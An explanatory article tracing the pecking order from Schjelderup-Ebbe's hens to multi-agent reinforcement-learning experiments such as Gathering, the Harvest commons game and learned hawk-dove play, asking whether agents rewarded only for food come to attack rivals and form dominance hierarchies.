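# Emergent dominance hierarchies among reinforcement-learning agents without evolved drives

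## What is a dominance hierarchy, and why ask whether a learning machine could form one?

A dominance hierarchy, or pecking order, is the pattern of who gives way to whom among individuals that live together and compete for the same things, such as food, mates or a place to roost. Biologists have described such hierarchies in insects, fish, birds and mammals, including humans. The idea goes back to Thorleif Schjelderup-Ebbe, a Norwegian boy who spent his summers watching domestic hens.

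Thorleif Schjelderup-Ebbe was six and on holiday outside Oslo when he learned to tell the hens in a yard apart and gave them names, according to his son's account, recorded in *A Remembrance of Thorleif Schjelderup-Ebbe* (Price, 1995). His mother later bought him ten or twelve hens of his own, and at about ten he began to record in a notebook which bird was master of which. He published the observations in 1922. *The centennial of the pecking order* (Strauss, Curley and colleagues, 2022) recounts that the hens often pecked one another when they competed for food, but that some hens, the "despots", could peck all the others, while some were pecked by everyone. Schjelderup-Ebbe called the resulting list a *Hackliste*. Word Histories' *'pecking order'* (2025) traces the English phrase to 1927, when a translator used it for the German *Hackordnung* in a book by the zoologist Friedrich Alverdes.

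*Social Hierarchy in Flocks of the Canary* (Shoemaker, 1939) summarizes this work as finding that two hens usually settled their positions at their first meeting, and that the result held until the lower bird revolted and won. Masure and Allee soon checked the work in *The Social Order in Flocks of the Common Chicken and the Pigeon* (1934). They watched 13 young hens in Chicago for 60 days and worked out the whole order. The top hen pecked all 12 others, the next pecked 11, and so on down to a hen that pecked nobody. Higher-ranking hens often took food straight from the bills of lower-ranking ones, which did not resist.

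### Relationship, hierarchy and line

A *dominance relationship* is a stable pattern between two individuals in which one regularly claims a contested resource and the other yields. Strauss and colleagues explain that the modern field is based on a similar definition by the biologist Carlos Drews. Drews required repeated contests, a consistent winner, and an opponent that yields by default instead of escalating, so neither a single fight nor a long feud that both sides keep up is enough to establish dominance.

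Dominance can be more or less regular. Among the Chicago hens, the lower-ranking bird almost never pecked back. Masure and Allee also kept pigeons, and in most pairs both birds pecked each other. One pigeon sometimes chased another at the start of an hour and fled from it before the end, so Masure and Allee had to count retreats and call the bird that retreated less often dominant.

Researchers who study software agents need a similar count. Rachum, Nakar and colleagues (2024), in *Emergent Dominance Hierarchies in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, define an agent's *aggressiveness* as the share of time steps in which it chooses the action that reduces the other agent's reward. Let g(i) and g(j) stand for the aggressiveness of agents i and j when they face each other. Then i dominates j if

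g(i) − g(j) > η,

where η is a threshold between 0 and 1 that the experimenter picks. Two agents that each attack 90 per cent of the time are both highly aggressive, but the difference is zero and neither dominates. If one attacks 90 per cent of the time and the other 10 per cent, the difference is 0.8, and with a threshold of one half the pair has a dominance relationship.

A *dominance hierarchy* is the full set of pairwise dominance relationships in a group. The hierarchy is *linear* if the animals can be ranked so that each one dominates every animal below it. For example, four animals form a linear hierarchy if A dominates B, C and D; B dominates C and D; and C dominates D.

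If D instead dominates A and the other five relationships stay the same, no ranking of the four can respect all six relationships, because A dominates B, B dominates D, and D dominates A. The trio of A, C and D also runs in a circle. Every pair still has a clear superior, so this is still a hierarchy, but a non-linear one. Biologists call a trio that runs in a circle cyclic or intransitive, and a trio that fits into an order transitive. When every pair in a group has a settled relationship, the hierarchy is linear exactly when no trio is cyclic. *Hierarchical development of dominance through the winner-loser effect and socio-spatial structure* (van Haeringen and Hemelrijk, 2022) therefore measures linearity by the proportion of complete trios that are transitive, adjusted for the proportion expected in a random network.

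The adjustment matters because some order arises by chance. If a coin toss decided each of the six relationships among four animals, 24 of the 64 equally likely outcomes would be linear. Linear orders are much less likely to arise by chance in larger groups. The 13 hens in Chicago formed 286 trios, of which coin tosses would make about 71 cyclic. The order that Masure and Allee recorded contains one cyclic trio, a little below the middle of the hierarchy. Their flock of 11 cockerels had six. Schjelderup-Ebbe had noticed cyclic trios too, according to his son, who remembered them from the childhood notebook. Strauss and colleagues report that hierarchies across species are consistently more transitive than expected by chance. The proposed causes include differences in strength as well as winner and loser effects, in which the result of one contest changes an individual's chances in the next.

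### A relation, a trait or a wish

Dominance is a relationship between two individuals. In the linear example, B is dominant over C and D but subordinate to A, so calling B "dominant" is incomplete without saying over whom. Individual traits such as size, age or strength may help decide which member of a pair yields.

An intervention by Shoemaker shows the difference, because it reversed the dominance between two male canaries by changing where one of them could live. The birds, numbers 58 and 98, fought mostly in or near the small cage that 98 held as its territory, and 98 won most of these fights. Shoemaker then attached another cage, far from the neighbour that had been driving 58 out of its own cage. Bird 58 soon held the new cage, and from then on it dominated 98.

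Such relationships also depend on the birds telling each other apart. Hens can recognise many others and remember whether they rank above or below each one, according to Stanford University's *Dominance Hierarchies*; one hen recognised 27 individuals.

Biologists eventually agreed to treat dominance as a property of relationships, and rank as a convenient summary of an individual's place among them. In the mid-twentieth century, Strauss and colleagues write, primatologists often used access to food or mating success as a stand-in for dominance. They then found that these measures often did not correlate with each other or with aggression, and some doubted that the concept was worth keeping.

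Dominance is also different from a wish to dominate. A hen that wants only grain but has found that the others move aside when she pecks would meet Drews's definition as fully as a hen that enjoys ruling. Schjelderup-Ebbe believed that dominant hens did enjoy it, and in a 1935 chapter he described the despot's face as radiant with "satisfied pecking-lust". According to El-Hai's *The Chicken-hearted Origins of the 'Pecking Order'* (2016), he also thought that hens inherit their acceptance of the hierarchy rather than learn it. But his 1935 chapter also describes a physical benefit of rank, since hens that ruled over many others grew stout, while hens with nearly everyone above them were thin and restless.

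### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods in which a computer program learns from the consequences of its actions. The program, or *agent*, acts in an *environment*, which may be a game, a simulated field with food in it, or a physical workplace. At each step the agent receives an *observation*, for instance that there is food to the left and another agent beside it. It then chooses an *action*, such as moving, eating or attacking. The environment changes, and the agent receives a *reward*, which is a number, such as 1 for a piece of food and 0 otherwise. The agent's *policy* is the rule it uses to choose an action based on what it observes.

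The agent's choices are more or less arbitrary at first. The learning algorithm then adjusts the policy so that actions followed by more reward become more frequent, without anyone telling the agent which action is right. The agent has to keep experimenting to some extent, since it cannot find out what an action brings without trying it. The designer chooses the reward and the rules of the environment, and the agent learns whatever behaviour it finds to work.

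An action can pay off long after the agent takes it. The quantity that the agent learns to increase is therefore a sum over present and future rewards, called the *return*:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on. The *discount factor* γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the agent gives to later rewards. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) gives an example with γ = 0.99, where a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it is 15 steps away and 0.84 if it is 17 steps away, so the agent has a slight reason to reach the reward sooner. With γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts.

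The discount factor γ can strongly affect whether an agent learns to attack. Suppose driving off a rival reduces an agent's reward by 1 unit now, through lost time or injury, and adds 3 units from extra food two steps later. With γ = 0.9, the attack is worth −1 + 0.81 × 3 = 1.43, so learning will favour it over doing nothing. With γ = 0.5 and the same reward for food, the attack is worth −1 + 0.25 × 3 = −0.25, so learning will discourage it.

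A hierarchy needs several agents, and these can all learn at once. Treating the group as a single decision-maker soon becomes impractical as agents are added, because the number of possible action combinations grows so quickly. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calculates that ten agents with five actions each have 9,765,625 joint actions. The simplest alternative is to use *independent learners*. Each agent learns from its own observations and reward, and treats the others as part of the environment.

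The other agents are learning too. The same action in the same observed situation may bring food today and a fight next week, because another agent has changed its policy in the meantime. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026), a paper on multi-agent reinforcement learning, calls this the moving target problem, because the best response for one agent may change each time another updates its policy. An agent therefore can't learn once and for all whether attacking is worthwhile, since that depends on how its rivals have learned to respond.

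### Where aggression could come from

Suppose that one agent attacks another over food and the rival retreats. The attacker's reward for the encounter can be split into parts:

reward = food − injury + b × win

"Win" is 1 if the rival retreats and 0 otherwise, and b is the value of winning apart from the food. The possible origins of aggression differ in whether b exists and, if so, where it comes from.

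With an *evolved drive*, b is positive because of natural selection. Ancestors that liked to win, or hated to yield, left more offspring. Their descendants inherited these preferences, so they may fight even when there is nothing to eat. Selection can also be simulated on a computer. Olof Leimar's simulation of social dominance, which Rachum and colleagues contrast with their own, combines learning with a genetic algorithm, a program that imitates natural selection.

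With an *intrinsic reward*, a designer writes b into the program, for example by giving the agent a point for every rival it chases away. Agents trained this way may well fight, but the designer has rewarded them for doing so. A designer can also leave out reward and program attacks as a rule. In DomWorld, a long-running model of animal groups, the agents that van Haeringen and Hemelrijk studied always attack any agent they meet within their personal space. Such a model can help explain what shape a hierarchy takes once animals fight, but not why they would start fighting.

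The remaining possibility is to reward the agent for resources alone, so that b is zero. The agent gains reward from food and loses it from injury, but winning, attacking and rank bring no reward in themselves. If the agent learns to attack regularly, it does so because attacks have led to more food. Rachum and colleagues built their experiment this way, with a standard learning algorithm and no intrinsic rewards.

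Even with b set to zero, the experiment is not neutral, because the designer still decides how much food there is, how heavily injuries are penalized and whether an attacker can keep what it wins. A sufficiently lopsided choice would fix the outcome in advance. The agent has no built-in reward for dominating, but it still has a drive in one sense, since its reward for food functions like an appetite.

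No one can arrange this condition with hens. Dehnen, Arbon and colleagues point out in *How feedback and feed-forward mechanisms link determinants of social dominance* that high rank generally brings an animal more food and more chances to mate, and through these more offspring. Selection can therefore favour a taste for winning in the same animals that profit from it, and their behaviour rarely shows whether they are fighting for the benefits or for the win itself. Masure and Allee saw relatively little pecking when there was no food about, which suggests that the birds fought for the food. They also saw cockerels start fights with rivals whose rank relative to theirs was already fairly settled, and a second-ranking hen that pecked her inferiors more than the top hen did, which looks more like a taste for winning. But each observation also fits the other explanation. Selection could produce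 a fighting drive that food sets off, and a cockerel that challenges a settled ranking may gain a better place at the next meal.

The effect of hunger on fighting doesn't distinguish the two explanations either. Male fruit flies deprived of food fight harder over it than fed ones. Dehnen and colleagues cite this as evidence that animals match their effort to the value of the prize, but an inherited drive that rises with hunger would produce the same fights.

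In a simulation, an experimenter can remove the drive to dominate without removing the payoff. If a hierarchy still forms, an evolved taste for dominance isn't necessary for one, though it may still play a part in hens. If no hierarchy forms, the conclusion is weaker, because a different learning algorithm or food supply might have changed the result. The test also bears on Yann LeCun and Anthony Zador's claim, made about artificial intelligence, that intelligence by itself brings no drive to dominate.

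Can agents rewarded only for obtaining resources learn to attack their rivals and form a stable hierarchy, as hens do? If they can, how strongly does that count against the expectation that machines without evolved drives will not seek to dominate?

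## Can reward for food alone teach agents to attack each other?

Reward for food alone can teach agents to attack each other, as two 2017 experiments from DeepMind, an AI laboratory in London, showed. Both used simple computer games in which agents earned points only for collecting apples. The agents could also fire a beam that temporarily removed a rival from play, and in some settings they learned to fire it often.

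### Two agents and a patch of apples

Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) introduced Gathering, a two-player grid game, in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*. A player receives a reward of 1 for each apple it collects, and the apple grows back after a fixed number of steps. At each step a player can move in one of four directions, turn left or right, stand still, or fire a beam straight ahead. Two hits remove the other player from the game for a fixed number of steps. That player loses no reward, but it can't collect apples while it is away. An episode lasts 1,000 steps.

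Both players were independent learners. Each had its own deep Q-network, a neural network that takes in the player's view of the grid as an image and estimates the return from each of the eight actions. The player chose its actions at random at first. Later it mostly took the action with the highest estimate, though it still acted at random in 10 per cent of steps. The network learned by revising its estimates from a store of past steps, according to the rule

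Q(o, a) ← Q(o, a) + α [r + γ max Q(o′, a′) − Q(o, a)].

Here Q(o, a) is the estimated return from taking action a after observing o, r is the reward that followed, and o′ is the next observation. The "max" term is the highest estimate for any action the player could take next, γ is the discount factor, and α sets the size of each revision.

Under this rule, a player can learn to value a shot even though shooting earns no points. Collecting an apple raises the estimate for that action through r. For a shot, r is always zero, but a shot that removes the rival leaves the player alone with the apples. As the player learns to harvest them, its estimates for this new situation rise, and the term γ max Q(o′, a′) passes part of that value back to the shot.

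Leibo and colleagues varied how long apples took to grow back and how long a player stayed out of the game after being hit twice. They trained the players for 40 million steps (40,000 episodes) and measured aggressiveness as shots fired relative to the time both players were in the game. Players became highly aggressive when apples were scarce or removals were long, and fired less when apples were plentiful or removals were short. These differences appeared early in training and mostly lasted. Where the rate of firing changed later, it almost always rose.

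The measure counts all shots, including misses. A player with no apple in reach loses nothing by firing, so some of the extra shots in the poorest settings may have been idle. Idle firing doesn't explain the effect of removal time, however, because how long a rival is gone makes no difference to a player firing for no reason.

### What an attack is worth

A simplified calculation shows why scarcity and removal time both matter. Suppose a player normally collects h apples per step. It stops collecting for five steps while it aims at its rival and hits it twice. The rival then stays away for N steps, and during that time the player collects x extra apples per step. The attack pays if

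x / h > (1 − γ⁵) / [γ⁵ (1 − γᴺ)].

The left side is the proportional gain in harvest while the rival is away. The table gives the smallest gain that makes the attack worthwhile.

| Rival stays away for | Gain needed if γ = 0.99 | Gain needed if γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 steps | 105% | 169% |
| 25 steps | 23% | 75% |
| 100 steps | 8% | 69% |

If two equally skilled players share a small supply of apples, removing one raises the other's harvest by 100 per cent. With γ = 0.99, that gain is easily enough to make an attack worthwhile if the rival is removed for 25 steps, but not quite enough if the removal lasts 5. If apples grow back faster than one player can eat them, the gain is zero, and no removal is long enough to make the attack worthwhile. The calculation leaves out the chance that the rival shoots first, and including it would make attacking more attractive.

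Leibo and colleagues found that a higher discount factor made agents more aggressive, and the two right-hand columns also suggest why. If removing the rival for 25 steps raises the harvest by half, attacking benefits an agent with γ = 0.99 but not one with γ = 0.9. When apples were very abundant, even agents with the higher discount factor did not learn to attack.

A high discount factor favours any action that reduces reward now but increases it later, not just attacks. In *Emergence of agriculture in an artificial society of reinforcement learning agents*, Hamon, Sánchez-Fibla and colleagues (2026) gave small groups of agents a choice between picking a wild plant of low value and tending a more valuable one, which needed water and tended to lose out to weeds. Each agent earned reward only for what it ate itself, minus small penalties for its actions. The agents took up farming when the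 discount factor was high and wild food was scarce. Much the same conditions had made players shoot each other in Gathering, so how agents learned to respond to scarcity depended on which actions with delayed rewards their environment offered.

Leibo and colleagues also compared two sizes of neural network, and agents with the larger one were more aggressive in Gathering. Attacking is harder to learn than collecting apples, which hardly depends on what the rival is doing. An attacker must turn towards a moving target, line up with it and hit it twice, and the larger network had more capacity to learn this.

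The same change had the opposite effect in Wolfpack, their other game, in which two wolves chase a prey. When one wolf touches the prey, every wolf within a set distance receives a reward, and the reward is larger if both are there. Some pairs learned to meet first and then hunt, while in others a wolf found the prey and waited for its partner to arrive. Hunting alone is easier than coordinating, and the larger network led to fewer lone captures. The larger network therefore helped agents learn the more difficult behaviour in each game, whether that was aggression or cooperation.

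Players in Gathering were less aggressive when Leibo and colleagues enlarged their store of past experience from 100,000 steps to a million. Their explanation is that extra experience of the rival helps a player dodge the beam more than it helps the player aim it.

Leibo and colleagues took policies that had become aggressive and policies that had stayed peaceful, and matched them against each other to find out what incentives the players faced. Where individual and joint interests conflicted, the payoffs usually formed a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player does better by attacking, whatever the other does, but both would do better if neither attacked. An aggressive player could take all the apples when its rival was peaceful. When its rival was aggressive, it was still better to shoot back, because the two players then took turns removing each other and each had some time alone, which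 a peaceful player would not get.

These payoffs make aggression easy to understand, but they don't lead to a dominance relationship. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, neither player gains by yielding, so we would expect both to keep firing.

### Twelve agents and a shared orchard

In Gathering, the experimenters decided how scarce the apples were, but in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017), the agents create the scarcity themselves. In this commons game, an apple grows back only if other apples remain within two squares of it. The chance is 1 per cent per step with one or two apples nearby, 5 per cent with three or four, and 10 per cent with more. An agent that eats the last apple in a patch earns one point, but no more apples grow there for anyone until the episode ends.

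A single hit from the beam removes an agent for 25 steps. As in Gathering, a hit does not directly change any agent's score. The only losses are the time the attacker spends chasing and aiming and the apples the victim misses. The agents used the same kind of deep Q-network as in Gathering.

An agent alone in an orchard learned to harvest without exhausting it. Twelve agents together behaved very differently and went through three phases.

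Perolat and colleagues call the opening phase naivety. The agents wandered about and ate apples when they came across them, and the orchard stayed healthy. They had no use for the beam while food was plentiful, and they soon learned not to fire it, becoming increasingly peaceful over roughly the first 900 episodes.

The agents were also getting better at finding apples, and this led to the phase called tragedy. From about episode 900, they all harvested as fast as they could, and the orchard had no time to recover. At the worst point, it was bare by about halfway through each episode. The agents then collected less than half as many apples as they had at the start of training, when they moved at random.

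From about episode 1,500, the harvest began to recover and the agents began to fight. Apples were now so scarce that an agent could gain by removing a rival that would otherwise have eaten them. At first the agents fired when very few apples were left, but later they fired when apples were increasingly plentiful. Over the same period, the total harvest rose to slightly above its original level.

Peace fell while the harvest rose because frequent firing kept part of the group out of the orchard at any moment. Each hit removed an agent for 25 steps, and the remaining agents were too few to strip the orchard. Perolat and colleagues checked this by training agents without the beam. Those agents often exhausted the orchard before the end of the episode and harvested much less sustainably than the agents that fought.

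The agents could have brought about the recovery without learning to protect the orchard, because each had a simpler reason to fire. Perolat and colleagues compared policies that used the beam with policies that did not, in groups of varying composition. After 3,000 episodes of training, an agent did better by tagging rivals, no matter how many others were tagging. The average harvest was highest when seven agents refrained, so if every agent followed its own interest, they would fire more than was good for the group. Once more than five agents refrained, each additional agent that stopped tagging helped the taggers and hurt the others that did not tag.

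### Territory and inequality

When twelve agents had the same powers on an open map, none could easily keep the others away, so Perolat and colleagues ran a version in which only one of the twelve could fire. That agent learned to hold a territory. It stayed in a smaller part of the map than the other agents, drove out any that entered, and collected more apples than the others did. The other eleven stripped most of the remaining map, while the agent that could fire generally kept a healthy stock of apples in its own area, since it could leave them uneaten without losing them to others.

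The experimenters had armed only this agent, so the run doesn't show how one agent could gain such an advantage over its equals. To study that, Perolat and colleagues gave all twelve agents the beam again and compared four maps. On the first, walls divided the map into regions with one entrance each. The second had the same layout, but the apples in one corner stood closer together and so grew back faster. The third had two extra entrances to each region, and the fourth had no inner walls. Harvests were more unequal on the maps where a region was easier to defend.

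Perolat and colleagues then checked whether the agent that had done best in the first 1,000 episodes stayed ahead. It had no lasting lead on the maps with several entrances or no walls. On the map with single entrances and equal regions, the agent that first learned to exclude others did much better for a while, but then the rest caught up. The rest never caught up on the map with one richer corner.

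The difference is likely because agents on the equal map could learn the same trick and use it in another equally good region. The unequal map had only one best region, and a latecomer would have had to take it from an agent that already knew how to defend it. There, a small difference in when agents learned led to a permanent difference in income, even though they started with the same abilities.

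The 2017 experiments therefore show that agents can learn aggression, hold territory and become unequal without being rewarded for any of it, but they don't show a pecking order. In the commons game, Perolat and colleagues measured the total harvest, its equality, its sustainability and the amount of peace. All four are measures of the group, so they can't be used to tell which agent tagged which. If one agent were rich and the other eleven equally poor, for example, the harvest would be very unequal even though there was no ranking among the eleven.

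The beam removes an agent whether or not that agent has learned to give way, so being hit doesn't amount to submission either. An agent that had learned to stay out of another agent's region would be behaving more like a subordinate hen, but hit counts can't show whether an agent is avoiding the region or just happens to be elsewhere.

Agents in the commons game also lacked hens' ability to tell rivals apart by their looks, which made a pecking order harder to form. Each agent saw itself in blue and all the others in red. At most, it could learn that a certain place was dangerous or judge a rival by how it moved. In this respect, the agents were closer to Shoemaker's territorial canaries than to Schjelderup-Ebbe's hens.

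### Newer experiments with the same games

Researchers still use the commons game, now usually called Harvest. In recent work, agents rewarded only for their own apples still exhaust the orchard, and fighting has led to a recovery less reliably.

In *Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?*, Caftory, Zemach and colleagues (2026) reproduced the 2017 pattern with deep Q-networks in a single run. They then used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a newer and now more common algorithm that learns from recent experience and then discards it. With the same reward for apples, the PPO agents stripped the orchard and never recovered, even after prolonged training and under a range of settings.

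Caftory and colleagues suspect that the agents became trapped by their own experience. Once every agent is greedy, new experience comes only from exhausted orchards, and PPO has little else to learn from because it keeps no older experience. A deep Q-network can still learn from its store of earlier steps. But the farmers that Hamon and colleagues trained also used PPO, and they learned to accept an early loss for a later gain. The problem therefore seems to come from combining PPO with this game.

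The choice of algorithm can't be the whole explanation either. In *Gossip Agents*, Wu and Silva (2026) trained ten independent deep Q-networks in Harvest as a baseline for a study of reputation. The average harvest per agent peaked near 67 apples early in training, then fell to about 50 and did not recover. Training continued for more than 5,000 episodes, well past the point at which the 2017 agents had begun to improve. These agents also put each other in time-out more often than agents that received extra reward for a good reputation. Removing rivals evidently doesn't always reduce harvesting enough to save the orchard. The map and group size also differed from those of 2017, so the comparison doesn't show what caused the different outcome.

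Walls did not help in a newer version of the game either. *SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested PPO agents on an open map, a map with two rooms that had one entrance each, and a map whose rooms had two entrances. With individual rewards, the agents' returns were 67, 71 and 69, and they left fewer than two apples standing on average. When all agents shared one reward, their returns were 420, 338 and 342. The almost identical returns under individual rewards give no sign that the rooms with a single entrance produced owners who look after their apples, although the 2017 results would lead one to expect it.

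This is a weak test of the 2017 result, though. In the main training runs, all the agents shared one network, so no agent could learn to exclude the others before they had learned it too. A hit also made the victim reappear elsewhere instead of keeping it out for 25 steps. Guo and colleagues measured harvests and remaining apples rather than hits, so their results don't show how often the agents fought.

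In other games, how much a hit achieves does seem to affect how often agents attack. *α-fair heterogeneous agent reinforcement learning* (2026) includes results for Cleanup, a related game in which apples grow only if agents keep a river clean, and a hit only moves the victim to a random place. With every algorithm compared, agents fired less as training went on and settled at between 50 and 100 shots per episode. The study is about learners that aim at fairness, which may also have reduced the firing. *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments* (2025) changes the strength of attacks directly, in a simulated ocean where agents compete for food. When an attack did half as much damage, so that one blow no longer killed, agents attacked much less often and spent more time eating. Selection over generations, not reward, shaped those agents, but the effect is in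 the same direction as that of removal time in Gathering.

In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Gallego (2026) asked two language models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to write a policy for ten players in Gathering as a computer program, and to improve it over three rounds to maximize the average reward per player. In one condition, the model received only that average after each round. A typical program from this condition divided the map into strips, one per player, and added detailed rules for combat, such as chasing a rival that had already taken one hit. In the other condition, the model also received measures of how equal, sustainable and peaceful the outcome had been. A typical program from this condition gave each player the apples nearest to it and never fired.

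All ten players ran the same program, so every successful shot removed a copy of the shooter and tended to lower the average that the model was supposed to raise. The combat rules wasted time, so a higher average can't be why they survived. The models may have taken the idea from text about games in their training data, or from the instructions, which described the beam as a way to remove rivals and offered a ready-made function for an "exploitative action". The deep Q-networks of 2017 had neither source. They started with random actions and could learn to fire only from the apples it gained them.

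## Why would two identical learners end up as a dominant and a subordinate?

Two identical learners can end up as a dominant and a subordinate when each gets the most reward by pressing if its rival yields and yielding if its rival presses. The second condition holds when a fight would lose each agent more reward than yielding would. Gathering met only the first condition, because shooting back earned more reward there than giving way.

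The simplest game of this kind is Chicken, which takes its name from a dare in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. Biologists study almost the same game under the name hawk-dove. Both players choose at the same moment between *hawk*, which means pressing a claim, and *dove*, which means yielding it. Rachum and colleagues built their experiment on groups from rounds of Chicken with these rewards for the player in the row:

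| | Rival plays hawk | Rival plays dove |
|---|---|---|
| **Play hawk** | −10 | 5 |
| **Play dove** | −2 | 0 |

### Two lopsided equilibria and a balanced one

A *Nash equilibrium* is a pair of policies where neither player can do better by changing only its own. If player A always plays hawk, player B loses 2 by yielding and 10 by fighting, so B should yield. If B always yields, A gets 5 from hawk and nothing from dove, so A should play hawk. These policies form one equilibrium, with 5 for A and −2 for B. In the other, the roles are swapped.

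There is also an equilibrium in which both players choose at random. Rachum and colleagues don't discuss it, but it follows from their payoffs. If B plays hawk with probability q, A can expect

hawk: 5(1 − q) − 10q = 5 − 15q

dove: 0(1 − q) − 2q = −2q

so A's gain from playing hawk instead of dove is 5 − 13q. This is zero when q = 5/13, or about 0.385. If both players press with that probability, neither can do better by changing. Each then averages −2 × 5/13, or about −0.77 per round. They fight in about 15 per cent of rounds, and those fights cost more than they earn in all the others.

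At this balanced point, A and B are equally aggressive, so neither dominates the other. Two learners may not end up there, even if they are identical.

### How a small difference grows

Let p and q be the probabilities that A and B play hawk. A gains 5 − 13q by playing hawk, and B gains 5 − 13p. If A happens to play hawk slightly more than 5/13 of the time, B's gain turns negative and B learns to play hawk less. Once q falls below 5/13, A's gain is positive and A learns to play hawk more, which gives B even more reason to yield.

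The table below follows two learners that start almost equal, at 0.51 and 0.49. Its figures are calculated from the payoffs, not taken from an experiment. At each step, p changes by 0.1 × p(1 − p)(5 − 13q), and q changes by the same formula with p and q swapped. The factor p(1 − p) makes a player change more slowly when it already does nearly the same thing every time.

| Step | A plays hawk (p) | B plays hawk (q) | A's gain from hawk | B's gain from hawk |
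|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.51 | 0.49 | −1.37 | −1.63 |
| 4 | 0.44 | 0.38 | 0.07 | −0.71 |
| 8 | 0.48 | 0.31 | 1.03 | −1.23 |
| 12 | 0.64 | 0.17 | 2.82 | −3.29 |
| 16 | 0.90 | 0.02 | 4.77 | −6.74 |
| 20 | 0.99 | 0.00 | 5.00 | −7.90 |

Both players fight too often at first, so both learn to press less. B learns this slightly faster because A is slightly more aggressive. By step 4, B has dropped just below 5/13 while A is still above it, and from then on they move apart.

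B's average reward first rises from −1.82 to about −1.15, then falls to nearly −2. Yet every change B makes improves its reward, given what A is doing at the time. B's reward falls because A is also learning, and A learns to press because B yields.

If p and q were exactly equal, the formula would keep them equal and take both to 5/13. Real learners don't stay equal, because each learns from a limited sample of rounds and those samples differ by chance. Realpe-Gomez, Szczesny and colleagues simulated this in *Fixation and escape times in stochastic game learning* (2011), using a hawk-dove game with milder payoffs. Both players began by playing hawk 10 per cent of the time. They moved towards the balanced point together, drifted apart near it, and ended with one playing hawk and the other dove. Which player became the hawk was random.

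The learners revised their policies only after a batch of rounds, so larger batches meant less noise. The time until the learners had fully separated grew with the logarithm of the batch size. Exponential growth in their differences would produce this pattern, because a smaller initial difference would only delay the split.

Heavy exploration can prevent this split. Many learners choose each action with a probability proportional to exp(estimated reward/τ), where a higher "temperature" τ makes their choices more random. According to *Dynamics of Boltzmann Q-Learning in Two-Player Two-Action Games* (2011), the lopsided outcomes of such games are stable and the balanced one is unstable as long as players explore little enough. By calculation, the balanced outcome for the Chicken payoffs above becomes stable once τ exceeds about 3.2. At that high temperature, a player that stood to gain 5 by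 pressing would still yield about one time in six.

### Who gains from the split

When one player dominates, the pair gets 5 − 2 = 3 in total, compared with 0 when both yield. Chicken with these payoffs therefore fails a usual condition for a social dilemma, that mutual yielding is best for the pair. B is still worse off being dominated, getting −2 instead of 0. The players could also take turns pressing, which would give each an average of 1.5.

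Biologists usually choose payoffs that are less favourable to dominance. Two doves share the prize or have equal chances of getting it, so they receive as much in total as a hawk and a dove. Realpe-Gomez and colleagues used payoffs of this sort, and their players still separated, so the split doesn't depend on a hawk and a dove receiving more in total than two doves. Each learner responds only to its own reward, and the split requires only that a learner get more reward by playing hawk against a dove and dove against a hawk.

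The second requirement depends on how much each player loses in a fight. If each lost 1 instead of 10, A's gain from pressing would be 5 − 4q, which is positive whatever B does. Both would learn to press all the time, as in a Prisoner's Dilemma. In *Dominance, sharing, and assessment in an iterated Hawk–Dove game*, Hall, Porter and Dawkins (2020) simulated animals that competed repeatedly and remembered the previous round. Sharing was stable only when fights did little harm and the rivals were closely matched in strength, and dominance was stable in most other cases. Two identical learners are evenly matched, but each loses 10 in a fight over a prize of 5, so they meet only one of the two conditions for sharing.

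### The same equation in evolution

The formula behind the table comes from evolutionary biology, where it is known as the *replicator equation*. Suppose a share p of a population are hawks and the rest are doves. If each type reproduces according to its success, the share of hawks changes at the rate

dp/dt = p(1 − p)(hawk's payoff − dove's payoff).

In *Learning through reinforcement and replicator dynamics*, Borgers and Sarin (1997) showed that a simple learner follows the same equation. Garrido-Merchán (2026) sets out the learning rule, which requires rewards between 0 and 1, in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*. When the learner plays hawk and receives a reward u, it raises p by αu(1 − p), where α is a small step size. When it plays dove and receives u, it lowers p by αup.

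Since the learner plays hawk with probability p and dove with probability 1 − p, the average change in p is

p × αu(hawk)(1 − p) − (1 − p) × αu(dove)p = αp(1 − p)[u(hawk) − u(dove)].

Apart from the constant α, this is the replicator equation. The learner becomes more likely to repeat an action in proportion to the reward that followed it, so the action with the higher average reward is chosen more and more often, without the learner ever working out which action is better.

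The Chicken payoffs fit the rule if we add 10 to each and divide the result by 15. At α = 0.01, each step in the table then corresponds to about 150 rounds of play, and the whole split takes about 3,000 rounds.

The learners match the replicator equation exactly only as α shrinks towards zero, and only over a fixed stretch of time. With a larger α, two players that happen to yield to each other many times in a row may both settle on dove, because the rescaled reward for two doves is positive and strengthens the habit. That outcome would be unstable under the replicator equation. Rachum and colleagues used PPO, which follows a different learning rule from the one in the theorem.

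However, the exact learning rule matters less than whether it moves learners toward the better-paying action. In *Sampling Dynamics and Stable Mixing in Hawk–Dove Games*, Arigapudi, Heller and Schreiber (2021) consider two populations, such as buyers and sellers, whose members bargain with each other. They recall the established result that if the better-paying action always becomes more common, one population ends up all hawks and the other all doves from almost any starting point. The same split appeared in two laboratory experiments that showed participants the exact payoff of each action.

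Arigapudi and colleagues also found an exception: if newcomers permanently choose an action after seeing only a few past encounters, a rare event can mislead them, and the populations may remain in an inefficient mixture where hawks often meet hawks. An agent that keeps revising its policy over thousands of rounds is less prone to this problem.

The same equation describes evolution and learning here, but p is the share of hawks in a population in evolution and one individual's probability of pressing in learning. The share of hawks rises because hawks leave more offspring, while a learner's probability of pressing rises because pressing has brought that individual more reward. The learner inherits nothing and needs no drive to win. It is therefore impossible to tell from a hawk-and-dove outcome alone whether selection or learning produced it.

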